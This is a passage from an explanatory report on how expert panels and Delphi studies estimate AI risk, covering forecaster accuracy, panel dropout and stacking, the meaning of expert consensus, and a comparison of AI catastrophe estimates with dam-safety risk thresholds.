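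Both groups also expected to learn a good deal from whether their own peers changed their minds. An anonymous median from a mixed panel doesn't show this. Organisers could report each group's answers separately, so that a superforecaster would notice if other superforecasters began to worry. But this would also increase the influence of each group's majority on its members, and might deepen the division it was meant to explain.

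Opinions also move slowly outside AI. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* surveyed scholars who had taken part in adversarial collaborations. About 34 percent said the work had shifted beliefs, 24 percent said it had not, and 41 percent gave more complicated answers. Some said they had learned when their own theory held and when their opponent's did, a kind of progress that a consensus percentage can't show.

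### Experts and superforecasters compared

By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had resolved. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that superforecasters were about as accurate as experts answering questions in their own field. The most and least accurate groups differed by only 0.18 standard deviations, which was not statistically significant.

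Both groups underestimated how fast AI would improve, but the superforecasters underestimated it more, a difference the averages don't show. The table shows the probability each group had given to the actual outcome on four measures.

| AI result | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (mathematics problems) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score on MMLU (questions across many subjects) | 25% | 7.2% |
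| Score on QuALITY (understanding long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

On climate technology, the experts were less accurate than the superforecasters. They expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 per kilogram in 2024 and the superforecasters expected $4.50, but it cost $7.50. The experts' forecast of how much carbon dioxide machines would be capturing from the air by 2024 was also too high, by a factor of about 60, and the superforecasters' was too high by a factor of about 32. Experts expected faster change than superforecasters did in both fields, and were more accurate only on AI, where change came quickly.

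The median of many forecasts was more accurate than a typical individual's forecast by roughly one standard deviation, more than five times the gap between the best and worst groups. This gain came even though the two sides had hardly moved towards each other on the big questions. Pooling doesn't require convergence and often works better without it, because people who still disagree make different mistakes that partly cancel.

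Individual forecasters did no better than two simple rules, one that assumed no change and one that extended the current trend. The pooled forecasts showed weak signs of beating the no-change rule but not the trend rule. The institute notes that many questions concerned rare events that did not happen or quantities that change slowly, which favours such rules. The no-change rule would fail badly on the AI benchmarks in the table.

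These results don't show which camp is right about extinction. The institute divided participants into four groups by their short-term accuracy and found no significant relationship between accuracy and estimates of the risks by 2100. A superforecaster who expected the Olympiad result too late might still be right that an AI would find it very hard to kill everyone, since that also depends on biology, geography and politics, as well as on how fast AI improves.

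More of the questions will have answers in 2030, including whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will by then have affirmed that artificial general intelligence exists. The superforecasters gave this a 1 percent chance and the experts 9 percent. If he has, it would be evidence that both groups, especially the superforecasters, underestimated the pace of AI progress, but it would not settle how dangerous such a system is.

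## Dropout and the choice of panel

The experiments on feedback and anonymity mostly followed the same people from one round to the next. In real Delphi studies, organisers choose whom to invite, and some panellists leave before the end. Selection and dropout can each produce a consensus even if the panellists learn nothing from each other.

### How dropout creates agreement

Twenty panellists vote on whether governments should require outside audits of the largest AI models, and consensus requires 75 percent agreement. Fourteen agree, which is 70 percent, so the measure falls short. Before the next round, four opponents and one supporter leave. The remaining 15 repeat their answers, but the 13 who agree now make up 87 percent of the panel, so the organisers report a consensus although nobody has changed their mind.

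Nobody knows how the five panellists who left would have answered in the second round. If all five had opposed audits, 13 of 20 would have been in favour, or 65 percent. If all five had supported them, 18 of 20 would have been in favour, or 90 percent. The criterion lies inside that range, so we can't tell from the second round whether the full panel would have passed the measure. The width of the range always equals the share of the panel that left, here 25 percentage points.

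Organisers can respond in several ways, which give different answers in this example.

| Remedy | Support for audits | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Report only people who completed every round | 87% in both rounds | Leaves out the dissenters who left |
| Carry forward each leaver's last answer | 70% | Assumes that feedback would not have changed the leavers' minds |
| Compare the first answers of leavers and stayers | 20% of leavers, 87% of stayers | Misses real differences in small panels |
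| Invite the leavers back | 78% if the supporter and two dissenters return | Some people stay away |

Reporting only the 15 completers removes the false impression that the panel moved, since 87 percent of them agreed in every round, but it still gives the false impression that the panel agrees. Carrying forward the leavers' last answers gives the right result here because nobody changed their mind. If the feedback had contained a persuasive argument, this method would understate its effect, because the leavers never read it.

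In the example, comparing leavers with stayers would alert the organisers to a problem, because if leaving had nothing to do with opinion, at least four of the five leavers would be dissenters only about 1.4 percent of the time. But if three dissenters and two supporters had left instead, 12 of the remaining 15 panellists would be in favour, or 80 percent, and the measure would still pass. Chance alone would put at least three dissenters among the leavers about 13 percent of the time, so a standard test would find no significant difference. In a panel this small, a non-significant result is weak evidence that dropout did no harm.

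Organisers can make the comparison only if they know who gave which answer. *Core outcome research measures in anal cancer (CORMAC)* describes a plan to give each participant a number at the start, so that researchers can link a person's answers across rounds without showing names to the panel.

Medical researchers often work with a rule of thumb instead. *Developing a Core Outcome Set and a Core Outcome Measurement Set*, a Delphi about reducing the use of physical restraints in intensive care, states that there is no strict limit but that researchers generally accept a dropout rate of up to 20 percent. Who drops out matters more than the rate, however. In the audit example, the rule would allow all four dissenters to drop out, which would raise support to 14 of 16, or 88 percent, even higher than with five leavers.

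### Who leaves

Most people who leave a Delphi study probably do so because they are busy. *Beyond the canvas*, a Saudi study on recognising artistic talent, reports why nine of its 120 panellists didn't return for the second round. Five cited lack of time, three personal reasons and one lack of interest. None cited disagreement, though lack of time can also be a polite excuse for leaving a discussion that seems pointless.

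According to *The COMET Handbook*, a guide to using Delphi studies to choose what clinical trials should measure, dropout also depends on holidays, the length of the questionnaire, the time between rounds and how the organisers recruited the panel. One study that approached fewer than ten known experts lost nobody. Another, which invited researchers who had published relevant trials, lost two of its 12 participants. Personal recruitment may keep people on a panel, but organisers who invite people they know may also be inviting people who think as they do.

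A few teams have checked whether the people who dropped out held different views from those who stayed. For *Development of a standardised set of metrics for monitoring site performance*, researchers asked people who work on clinical trials to score metrics for monitoring the participating hospitals. Of the 277 people who completed the first round, 211 completed the third. The researchers found no evidence that those who dropped out had scored the metrics differently, and 95 percent of participants had at least three years' experience at both the start and the end. With 66 dropouts to compare, the researchers would probably have noticed a moderate difference.

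*Defining Quality Standards for Intensive Home Based Treatment Programs for Youth* had much heavier dropout. Only 38 of 74 panellists returned for the second round, and again the researchers found no significant difference in first-round ratings between those who returned and those who left. But because they made many comparisons, they counted only p-values below 0.001 as significant. With groups of 38 and 36, the averages had to differ by about 0.8 standard deviations to pass that test. Dissenters could have left at a noticeably higher rate without the researchers detecting it.

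Questionnaire design may also affect who stays. In *Rating versus ranking in a Delphi survey*, researchers randomly assigned 36 patients and clinicians either to rate items separately or to rank them against one another. Five of the 18 people who ranked items dropped out, compared with one of the 18 who rated them, though the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.177). Four of the five who left the ranking group were ordinary clinic patients, so clinicians' share of that group rose from 44 to 54 percent. If this pattern is real, a tiring questionnaire can increase the share of professionals on a mixed panel.

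Ojanen and colleagues dropped ranking questions after their first round because panellists had found them difficult. Saeri and colleagues asked for each person's top three concerns partly because ranking 24 risks would have been too demanding.

All the comparisons above come from health research, where panellists mostly want the same thing and differ over details. Experts on an AI panel may disagree about whether the subject deserves attention. Someone who thinks catastrophic AI risk is a fantasy has little reason to complete a third round of estimates, so the reassuring medical results may not carry over.

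### Participation in the AI studies

The AI studies differ widely in how many of the people they invited took part and how many of those finished.

| Study | Invited | Took part | Completed every round |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 survey on practices of AGI companies | 92 | 51 (55%) | One round only |
| 2024 survey on risk thresholds | 379 | 166 (44%) | One round only |
| Saeri and colleagues | 826 through two tracked channels | 163 of those 826 (20%); 272 in all | 214 of 272 (79%) |
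| Ojanen and colleagues | 203 | 22 (11%) in round one, 19 in round two | 12 of 22 (55%) |
| Romanosky and colleagues | Unknown | 24 | Unknown |

SaferAI's panels were smaller still. Eleven of 20 invited experts accepted a place in its pilot, and nine of 43 joined the ransomware study.

Saeri and colleagues lost 58 of their 272 participants (21 percent), but dropout probably did little to create agreement in their study. For each risk, the number of experts who rated it, which ranged from 34 to 163, matches the number of the original 272 who claimed expertise in it. This suggests that the team kept the last answers of people who left. The drawback is that some of the final ratings come from people who never saw the later feedback.

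Ojanen and colleagues report that 63 percent of panellists returned, but that figure is 12 of the 19 people who answered the second round. Measured against the original 22 panellists, retention was 55 percent. Both rounds used the same contact list, so the seven newcomers had ignored the first invitation. This resembles the remedy of inviting people back, except that newcomers have no first-round answers. Because the two rounds asked different questions, dropout couldn't create a false change in any item's ratings, but it could still tilt the second-round ratings towards the views of people who had time to answer.

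The size of the final panel in the RAND study is unclear. RAND gives 24, but ThinkTankWeekly's summary gives 16, which could be a mistake or the number who finished all three rounds. RAND's figure is the better one for the panel as a whole. If only 16 finished, a third of the panel dropped out, which could account for much of the growing scepticism about feasibility.

Suppose all 24 experts gave a measure an average feasibility rating of 3.0 in the first round, with the eight who later left averaging 3.6 and the other 16 averaging 2.7. If the 16 repeated their ratings, the average would fall to 2.7 without anyone becoming more sceptical. A table of first-round ratings for the people who finished would show whether this happened.

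Non-response to the invitation leaves a bigger gap than dropout in both the 272-expert study and the European one. Of the 826 people whom Saeri and colleagues invited through tracked channels, 663 didn't take part and so left no earlier answers to carry forward. The method of bounds is almost uninformative here, because if 90 percent of the 163 participants agreed on something, support among all 826 could be anywhere from 18 to 98 percent. Readers have to judge whether the people who answered are likely to differ from those who didn't, and consider how the organisers drew up the list.

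### Panel stacking

Kepp, Aavitsland and colleagues (2024), in *Panel stacking is a threat to consensus statement validity*, describe how organisers can build a consensus before sending out the first questionnaire by recruiting panellists with similar views. This stacking can happen when a project's chairs nominate people with strong preferences or allegiances that don't depend on the evidence. It can be unintentional, because people tend to know and recommend others who think like them.

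For *A multinational Delphi consensus to end the COVID-19 public health threat*, a study by Lazarus and colleagues in *Nature*, four co-chairs chose a core group of 40 experts, 29 of whom they knew well, and the core group proposed further members. The final panel had 386 people from 112 countries and territories, and it approved 41 statements and 57 recommendations. Average agreement with the statements rose from 89 percent in the first round to 96 percent in the third.

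Kepp and colleagues searched for the panellists' names in public campaigns for "Zero-COVID", the policy of eliminating the virus instead of limiting its spread. They found at least 14 of the 40 core members (35 percent) and at least 73 of the 367 panellists who agreed to be named (20 percent). Only two of the 73 had disclosed this. Kepp and colleagues estimate that key members of such campaigns made up less than 1 percent of the 720,801 scientists who published on COVID-19 in 2020 and 2021.

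That last comparison exaggerates the imbalance. Most of those scientists worked on narrow questions and never advised on policy, while a panel on ending a pandemic will attract people who have campaigned about it. A fairer comparison would be with other scientists who had taken public positions on policy, but nobody has a list of them.

The campaigners' votes also can't explain the result. If a panel of 100 people included 19 known campaigners, and 96 people agreed with a statement, including all 19, then 77 of the other 81 would agree, or 95 percent. Dropout doesn't explain it either. About 82 percent of the panel answered the final round on the statements, so support would be about 79 percent even if everyone who was missing had disagreed.

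The more serious criticism is that the organisers seem to have written statements that most of their panel already accepted, since agreement was 89 percent before any feedback. Kepp and colleagues point out that the final text never contains the words "lockdown", "learning loss", "cost-benefit" or "tradeoff". A panellist who thought that closing schools did more harm than good had no statement about school closures to reject. Panellists also accept positively worded statements more readily than negative ones, which raises agreement with whatever the organisers propose.

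Stacking through the choice of questions is harder to detect than stacking through votes, because the percentages look the same as in a fair process. It is also a risk when panel members have no shared politics, since the core group can leave a topic out on its own.

Kepp and colleagues aren't a random sample of scientists either. All are highly cited researchers who had published on COVID-19. The declarations of interest in the accepted manuscript of *Panel stacking is a threat to consensus statement validity* show that Michael Levitt had signed the Great Barrington Declaration, a 2020 statement against lockdowns. Another co-author, Kevin Bardosh, directs a charity that studies the effects of COVID policies. But they disclosed these interests, as they ask others to do, and readers can check their counts against published lists.

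They recommend that organisers review the evidence systematically before asking for opinions, recruit people with different views, disclose panellists' advocacy, and explain how they tried to avoid stacking the panel. They also cite guideline developers' advice against including people with strong prior views. That advice would be hard to follow for AI risk, because many of the people who know the subject best work for organisations that exist to reduce the risk or for companies that build the technology, and most informed people already have an opinion. Recruiting people from opposing camps and publishing their affiliations seems more practical than looking for neutral experts.

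Nomination by colleagues, known as snowball sampling, needs particular care because it can reproduce the tilt of the starting group. For example, a field might be split evenly between people who are worried about AI catastrophe and people who aren't, while eight of the organisers' first ten experts are worried. If each expert recommends the same number of colleagues, and four-fifths of those colleagues share the recommender's view, 68 percent of the new recruits will be worried (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2). If those recruits recommend others in the same way, about 61 percent of the next wave will be worried, so a longer chain gradually loses the tilt. Some tilt will remain if one side recommends more people than the other, which is likely when only one side thinks the topic is urgent.

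### Who sits on the AI panels

Saeri and colleagues recruited their panel from a database they had compiled of conference attendees, authors and professional referrals, and through nominations by participants, a public self-nomination form and professional networks. If the 163 people from the first two channels, the only ones tracked, are all among the 272, the other 109 (40 percent) came through the form and the networks. The team acknowledges that experts who nominate themselves may be more concerned about AI than experts in general.

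The entry requirements also favoured people who took AI risk seriously enough to study it. To qualify, people needed at least two years in a relevant role, such as work on AI governance or risk, or three substantial contributions to research on AI governance and risk. Of the 272, 269 had two or more years of work on AI risk. A computer scientist who read the arguments for catastrophic risk in 2022, found them weak and went back to designing databases would probably not have qualified.

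The table shows where panellists worked.

| Employer | Saeri and colleagues, 227 who gave one | Ojanen and colleagues, round one | Ojanen and colleagues, round two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Universities | 102 (45%) | 8 | 6 |
| Think tanks, NGOs and other research organisations | 54 (24%) | 7 | 7 |
| Government or EU institutions | 12 (5%) | 5 | 5 |
| Companies | 39 (17%), nine of them at frontier AI companies | 2 | 1 |
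| Other organisations | 20 (9%) | 0 | 0 |

Only 4 percent of the panellists who gave an employer worked for frontier AI companies, which build the most advanced models. Such employees are the most likely to know what unreleased systems can do and how carefully developers test them, but they also have a commercial interest in the answers. It isn't obvious which way including more of them would have shifted the results, since some are among the most worried people in the field.

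Men made up 68 percent of the panel. Of the 211 panellists whose region is known, 91 came from North America and 76 from Europe, together 79 percent. Another 17 came from Asia, 15 from Oceania, six from the Middle East, three from Latin America and the Caribbean, and two from Africa. The other 61 panellists' regions are unknown, so North Americans and Europeans could make up 61 to 84 percent of the whole panel. A narrow geographical mix probably matters little for judging whether a model could help design a weapon. It matters more for judging who is vulnerable, because a panel with five known members from Africa and Latin America may know little about, for example, how welfare agencies in those regions use AI.

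All 24 of RAND's experts were based in the United States, where the study's questions about federal law applied. Ojanen and colleagues looked for people with demonstrated expertise in digital policy, such as those who had published articles or worked in the relevant part of the European Commission. These criteria are sensible for a study of EU regulation, but they favour people whose careers depend on that regulation.

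The panels aren't entirely separate. Elie Alhajjar, one of the three researchers who ran the RAND study, and Malcolm Murray, who led SaferAI's, are both among the 188 authors of the 272-expert paper, many of whom sat on its panel. Two other authors work for Commonwealth Bank of Australia, which funded the study. Two people can't noticeably shift the results of a panel of 272, and the bank had no influence over the analysis. But readers know about these links only because the authors gave their affiliations. Readers can't check panellists who stayed anonymous the way Kepp and colleagues checked the COVID-19 panel.

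### What a different panel would change

A different panel would probably change the probabilities of catastrophe most. Saeri and colleagues chose specialists over forecasters with good track records, and they describe their figures as broadly consistent with forecasting platforms "within an order of magnitude", which allows for a tenfold difference. If half of each group of raters had been replaced by people whose probabilities were a tenth as high, the average for dangerous capabilities would fall from 21.5 to about 12 percent, and the average for weapons and cyberattacks from 21 to just under 12 percent. The averages for power centralisation, competitive dynamics and false information would all fall below 10 percent.

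In that example every risk shrinks by the same proportion, so the ranking stays the same. The finding that 18 risks exceed 10 percent therefore depends more on the panel than the ranking does. But a panel whose members worried about different risks might also rank them differently. An expert who doubts that AI will soon develop dangerous capabilities, for example, could still expect serious harm from unemployment.

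Findings based on medians depend less on who is on the panel than the label "consensus" does. Suppose 120 experts rate how responsible AI developers are for a risk, the median is 5, and 110 of them choose 4 or 5. Pulling the median below 4 would take more than 100 new members who choose 3 or less. But consensus requires 90 percent of ratings to be within one point of the median, and three new members who choose 3 would lower that share from 92 percent to 89. Nine employees of frontier companies could therefore not have changed who the panel held responsible, but a few more could have removed some of the consensus labels.

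A different European panel might have been less hostile to self-regulation. The percentages Ojanen and colleagues report imply that 16 of 20 people rejected continued reliance on it, counting one person who only partly completed the survey. Adding seven industry members who all favoured self-regulation would lower opposition to 59 percent, below the lowest threshold for consensus. Adding 13 would put opponents in the minority. The panel had almost nobody from industry, so the finding is best read as the view of European researchers, officials and campaigners. Company staff and other participants also disagreed over training compute in the 2024 threshold survey.

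The same panel's support for well-funded enforcement seems more reliable, although some of its members had a stake in it. The second round included five policymakers from the European Commission and Parliament, and the Commission's AI Office would receive some of the money. If all five had given enforcement resources the top score, the other 13 respondents would still have averaged 4.23 out of 5, above the whole panel's average for any other option.

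The RAND results are the hardest to test in this way, because a panel of 24 has few members from any one background. *Sample size determination across study designs in health professions education research* suggests 10 to 30 experts for a panel from a single discipline, but often 30 or more, and sometimes 60 to 90, when the panel must represent several groups. By that standard, RAND's panel and both rounds of the European study were small for subjects on which lawyers, engineers, companies and campaigners all have relevant views.

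Saeri and colleagues suggest that future studies could reweight their samples to represent different groups better. Organisers could, for example, average the ratings from each type of employer separately and then weight those averages equally. Their own study has too few ratings for this. If employees of frontier companies chose their areas of expertise as the other participants did, only about one to five of them rated each risk, and their average for environmental harm might be a single person's rating.

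## What an expert consensus can and cannot establish

Even a balanced panel that loses nobody can agree on something false. Its agreement shows what its members think, and a reader who wants to learn something about AI from it needs a further argument. That argument usually has three premises:

1. The panellists are competent to judge the question.
2. They judge it at least partly independently of one another.
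3. The best explanation of their agreement is that good evidence led them to the same answer. Rival explanations include a shared bias, a common interest and a vague question.

If all three hold, the agreement is evidence that the answer is right.

A panel's accuracy depends more on its members' competence than on its size. If 25 people each have a 60 percent chance of answering a yes-or-no question correctly, and judge independently, the majority is right about 85 percent of the time. If each has a 40 percent chance, the majority is right only about 15 percent of the time, and adding more such people makes the majority even less likely to be right.

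Nobody can be sure which kind of panel they have on AI risk. The questions also require knowledge of more than AI. The chance of a $100 billion cyberattack, for example, depends on criminals, insurers and network engineers as well as models. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that domain experts often give extreme outcomes much higher probabilities than superforecasters do.

### How many independent experts a panel is worth

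Experts' answers should be correlated because they concern the same world, but correlated errors are a problem. If the errors of *n* experts have a correlation of *r*, the group is equivalent to *n* ÷ (1 + (*n* − 1) × *r*) independent experts, the same formula that applied to copies of a language model. The table gives the result for three groups in the 272-expert study.

| Group | Experts | Worth if *r* = 0.05 | Worth if *r* = 0.3 |
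|---|---|---|---|
| Rated environmental harm | 34 | 12.8 | 3.1 |
| Rated dangerous capabilities | 120 | 17.3 | 3.3 |
| Whole panel | 272 | 18.7 | 3.3 |

However many people join, the effective number of independent experts can never exceed 1 ÷ *r*, where *r* is the average correlation between their errors. With a correlation of 0.3, recruiting another thousand similar experts would raise that number from 3.30 to 3.33. Ten people whose errors were uncorrelated with the first group's would add about 2.7 if the organisers weighted the two groups properly, even if those ten also had a correlation of 0.3 among themselves.

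Confidence intervals don't account for errors the experts share, because a shared error moves everyone's ratings in the same direction and leaves the spread unchanged. The interval for dangerous capabilities, 16.9 to 26.4 percent, implies a standard error of about 2.4 percentage points. If the experts' errors had a correlation of 0.3, the shared part would add a typical error of roughly 17 points. The 0.3 is only an illustration, because the correlation can't be measured from the ratings without knowing the right answers.

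### Dependence by design

A Delphi study seems to undermine the second premise by design. Panellists revise their answers after seeing the group's, so agreement in the last round is partly a product of the feedback from earlier rounds.

The philosopher Alvin Goldman illustrated the general objection with a guru whose thousand followers believe whatever the guru believes. Their agreement adds no evidence beyond the guru's own word. A second person's agreement counts only if that person is more likely to agree when the claim is true than when it is false. Miller (2013), in *When is consensus knowledge based?*, replies that critical discussion should strengthen the support for a group's conclusion, and that large groups can divide up the work of gathering evidence. Goldman's account leaves some room for this, since someone who thinks critically about another person's claim before accepting it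 is partly independent of that person.

Whether the exchange helps depends on what evidence each panellist has. Suppose three experts start from a 10 percent chance of some disaster, or odds of 1 to 9. Each then learns one fact that triples the odds, so each privately estimates 25 percent. If they learned three unrelated facts, sharing them should raise the odds to 27 to 9, or 75 percent, and the average of their separate estimates, 25 percent, would be far too low. But if all three read the same report, they have only one fact and should stay at 25 percent. If they mistake it for three facts, they will agree on 75 percent, which is far too high.

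The median is 25 percent in both cases, so panellists can't tell from numerical feedback which situation they are in. They can tell from written reasons, provided people say where their information comes from. This is the best defence of the Delphi method against the charge of manufactured agreement, but it applies only to studies whose panellists give reasons and read them. It is also a reason to publish both the first-round and last-round results. The first round shows how much support the answer had before panellists saw each other's views, and the last round should be the better estimate if they pooled evidence.

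### Sackman's attack and the replies

In a 1974 review, Sackman objected to the Delphi method as a whole. He advised people to stop using it until experiments had established its principles, and to work with social scientists trained in psychological measurement. RAND prepared and published the review for the Air Force, which had also sponsored RAND's first Delphi study.

According to O'Brien, an education researcher at Flinders University in Australia, Helmer called Sackman's review a "singularly vituperative attack" that rested almost entirely on misconception, and the journal *Technological Forecasting and Social Change* devoted a whole issue to responses in 1975. Another writer, Twiss, thought Sackman's conclusions lacked empirical support but could not be dismissed entirely, because publication by RAND had given them some credence. Neither reply settles much, because Helmer had helped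 to invent the method and RAND's reputation is not evidence about the method.

The later experiments, in which Delphi panels usually beat a simple pooling of separate answers, are a better response to Sackman because they support Delphi's validity, at least for questions with known answers. They don't show reliability, meaning that a second panel would give the same result as the first. The two groups in SaferAI's pilot ended 25 points apart on one question. Saeri and colleagues could have tested reliability by splitting their 272 experts at random into two panels that never saw each other's feedback. If both panels had ranked the same five risks highest, readers could trust the ranking more, though both panels could still share a mistake.

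Sackman was also right that training in questionnaire design is valuable. It might have helped catch the ambiguity over whether $100 billion means losses from one disaster or over five years. But Sackman's advice to stop using Delphi altogether goes too far, because a government that has to decide something about AI this year will consult experts in some way, and ordinary committees haven't met Sackman's standard either.

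### When agreement is a sign of knowledge

Miller's paper deals with the third premise. An agreed view might be right by luck. Experts might also agree because the evidence misleads them all, because they share a prejudice, or because they decided to speak with one voice for reasons unrelated to the truth. Miller argues that shared knowledge becomes the best explanation of their agreement when three conditions hold together, each of which is a matter of degree.

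For their agreement to count as evidence, experts must mean the same thing by their terms and use the same standards of evidence. Miller calls this "social calibration", which is different from the calibration of forecasts. People can agree without sharing meanings. According to one scholar, delegates to the 1994 United Nations population conference in Cairo could all accept the document it produced partly because terms such as "reproductive rights" stayed open to different readings. The 272-expert study has the same weakness wherever panellists read the severity scale differently.

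The agreement must also rest on several kinds of evidence that seem to support the same conclusion, with no contrary evidence ignored or suppressed. AI risks differ a lot in how well they meet this condition. An estimate of AI-enabled fraud can draw on crime reports, payment records and tests of what models can do. Saeri and colleagues say there are no historical rates to anchor estimates for misalignment, dangerous capabilities and power centralisation, and they found more disagreement about these risks.

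Finally, the people who agree must be socially diverse. Miller imagines a consensus that passive smoking doesn't cause lung cancer, supported by several kinds of study that all fit together. A reader who learned that tobacco companies had paid for every study would stop believing the conclusion, even though the evidence looked the same. The example is relevant to AI because much of the evidence about the most advanced models comes from the companies that sell them.

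A diverse group of experts can still agree on something false, because different biases can favor the same wrong answer. For about thirty years from the mid-1950s, doctors agreed that excess acid caused stomach ulcers. A prominent scientist's paper had seemed to refute the theory that bacteria caused them, accepted physiology suggested that bacteria couldn't live in the stomach, and drug companies earned more from lifelong antacids than they would from one course of antibiotics. In 1984 Barry Marshall swallowed the bacteria to challenge the consensus, and he later shared a Nobel Prize.

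Something similar could happen on an AI panel. A researcher who needs grants, a campaigner who wants a law and a company scientist who is proud of a powerful model have different motives, but all three might overrate what AI can do. Miller uses the ulcer case to defend the philosopher Miriam Solomon's view that a consensus can form when unrelated biases line up. Solomon's *Consensus in Science* (2001) argues more broadly that science has often progressed without consensus, so consensus has no special connection with truth. That is a good reason not to treat disagreement among AI experts as a failure, but agreement still has value when Miller's conditions hold.

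### Whether a panel should aim for consensus

In 1956 leading geneticists wrote a report on atomic radiation for the US National Academy of Sciences. They disagreed seriously about safe doses but hid this in the report. The philosopher John Beatty found that they did so because they feared physicists would otherwise claim the subject and thought the public would cope badly with uncertainty.

In *Should We Aim for Consensus?* (2010), Beatty and Alfred Moore asked what experts should do instead. They started from the idea that a group can accept a claim without every member believing it. For example, a member of a university department who preferred candidate B for a job can still accept candidate A as the department's choice. Beatty and Moore added the condition that members let a position stand as the group's because they think the deliberation was good, and called this deliberative acceptance.

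On this view, the group has no reason to hide a minority. *Explicating different ways of consensus making*, a paper from Ghent University, quotes its supporters' argument that a visible minority should inspire confidence, because it shows that the position survived a worthy alternative and that people who lost the argument felt heard and still let the result stand. The Ghent critics object that minorities are often unwilling to give in, and that sometimes no position convinces even half the group. Expecting the losers to endorse the outcome may therefore be unrealistic.

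That objection has some force for AI, because someone who expects human extinction may not be willing to let a mild recommendation stand. But Beatty and Moore's idea would be easy to try. A Delphi study ends by reporting the size of the minority and sometimes its reasons. Organisers could add two final questions, asking members whether the panel considered their reasons fairly and whether they accept the result as the panel's view. A government would learn more from a report that 85 percent supported a measure and most of the others thought the process fair than from the 85 percent figure alone.

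### Fact, forecast, feasibility and acceptability

The value of agreement also depends on what the panel agrees about. "Criminals have used AI to write malicious software" is a claim of fact. Expert agreement on it saves readers from studying the existing evidence, but if that evidence, such as police records, contradicted the experts, it should take precedence.

"AI-enabled attacks will cause $100 billion of damage by 2030" is a forecast. No record can settle it yet, so readers have to rely more on the panellists' agreement, which is stronger evidence the more competent and independent they are. People can score the forecast later, provided the organisers have defined the damage clearly.

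The claim that a regulator could audit every large AI model once a year is a judgement of feasibility, which mixes facts about staff and testing methods with guesses about politics. Expert agreement on such a judgement means most when the experts include people who would do the work, such as auditors and company engineers. That agreement also goes out of date quickly, as the change of US government during the RAND study shows.

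"A 10 percent chance of catastrophe is too high" and "developers should bear the responsibility" are value judgements, though each depends partly on facts. No later event could prove the panel wrong about how much risk is worth taking. Agreement on such statements shows that people like the panellists share a priority, and perhaps that this priority survived some criticism.

In medicine, an American consensus conference in 1977 and a Danish one in 1983 both considered screening for breast cancer, and the Danish one did not recommend general screening even for women over 50. The Ghent paper cites Solomon's explanation that countries with different resources and values may make different recommendations. Solomon gives the example that, because of the cost, Britain doesn't routinely offer mammograms to elderly women, while Americans give cost less weight. Adding more radiologists to a panel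 wouldn't settle how much a health service should pay for each year of life it saves.

The people who would bear the risk and receive the benefits should decide what is acceptable, usually through governments they can vote out. Being good at estimating a danger doesn't give anyone a special right to impose it on others or to forbid it. Moore argues in *Critical Elitism* that expert authority ultimately depends on public judgment, under conditions where people can protest, oppose and scrutinise.

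Experts can still help with the decision. They can explain what a proposed limit would mean in deaths, money and delayed products, and who would suffer the harm. They can point out when a government accepts a risk from AI that it forbids in aviation. Lawyers and ethicists may know arguments that voters haven't heard. In all these cases the experts contribute reasons, so a government should want their written rationales more than the percentage who agree.

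People can also agree on a policy while disagreeing about the reasons for it. Dryzek and Niemeyer (2006) separate values, beliefs and preferences, and argue that people can agree on one while disagreeing on another. One panellist may want audits because they fear bioweapons, and another because they dislike monopolies. Their shared preference for audits is useful to a legislator, but it isn't evidence that either is right about the danger.

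### From 10 percent to "intolerable"

Saeri and colleagues move from a forecast to a judgement of acceptability in one sentence. They write that under many risk-governance frameworks a 10 percent chance of catastrophe over five years would count as "intolerable" and probably trigger compulsory safeguards. In their conclusion they write "most" frameworks instead of "many", and the two works they cite for the claim are about American dams.

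The Bureau of Reclamation's *Public Protection Guidelines* (2022) cover about 360 dams and dikes in the western United States. The bureau's threshold for a dam whose failure would kill up to ten people is a 1 in 10,000 chance of failure a year. The threshold falls as the number of likely deaths rises, to 1 in a million a year for a thousand deaths or more.

A 10 percent chance over five years is about 2.1 percent a year. If all of that were the chance of a million deaths, it would be about 21,000 times the bureau's lowest line. If only a thousandth of it were, and the rest were the chance of financial loss or damage to democracy, the risk of a million deaths would still be about 21 times the line. The strongest point in favour of the paper's conclusion is that it could hold even if the experts were badly wrong.

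The dam guidelines fit AI poorly in other ways, though. The lines on the bureau's chart are based only on deaths, and the bureau has no numerical limit for incidents that cause economic damage without killing anyone, such as the 2017 spillway damage at Oroville Dam in California, which forced more than 180,000 people to leave their homes and cost over $1 billion to rebuild. Much of the panel's 10 percent could be the chance of $100 billion in losses, which the guidelines don't cover either.

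The lines also apply to one dam at a time, while each figure from the AI panel covers all the world's AI systems. If 360 separate dams each had the permitted 1 in 10,000 chance of failing in a year, there would be about a 16 percent chance of at least one failing within five years. The failures would be small, but the total would exceed 10 percent even though every dam met its limit.

The bureau cautions that its guidelines "do not make any broader claims about what failure threshold is tolerable". The 1 in 10,000 threshold comes from a comparison with the average American's annual chance of dying from any cause, which is about 90 times higher, so living below a dam adds little to it. The other work Saeri and colleagues cite explains the tolerable-risk guidelines of the US Army Corps of Engineers (USACE). USACE's *Interim Approach for Risk-Informed Designs for Dam and Levee Projects* (2022)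 lists as the first of these whether society is willing to live with the risk to secure the benefits, but the AI panel rated only harms.

Dam officials also treat how much risk is tolerable as a public decision. *National Dam Safety Program*, a page of guidance for regulators, calls it "a matter of policy" that varies from state to state. The bureau invited public comments on its draft guidelines. No comparable body has set a limit for AI as a whole.

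An estimate above the line doesn't settle what to do about a dam, either. The bureau's engineers have to write a case that weighs the estimate against the dam's design and condition, and a dam can stay above the line if there is a good argument for it. When they have little confidence in an estimate, they should start by improving it.

Dam engineers also rely on expert judgment, so their estimates differ from those for AI only in degree. But they describe each way a dam could fail, break it into a chain of events and estimate the probability of each link, and they can use about 60 past cases to estimate the number of deaths. SaferAI's attack scenarios are closer to this method than the 272-expert study, whose panellists gave one distribution for each whole category of risk.

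The panel never voted on the word "intolerable". The paper credits its many co-authors, a large share of them panellists, with reviewing and editing the text, so they put their names to the claim, but nobody can tell how many panellists would have accepted dam safety as the right comparison. Saeri and colleagues could have added a question asking what chance of each kind of catastrophe the panellists thought a government should accept. A government could then have weighed the panel's opinion on acceptability beside the public's.

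### Expert belief and calibration

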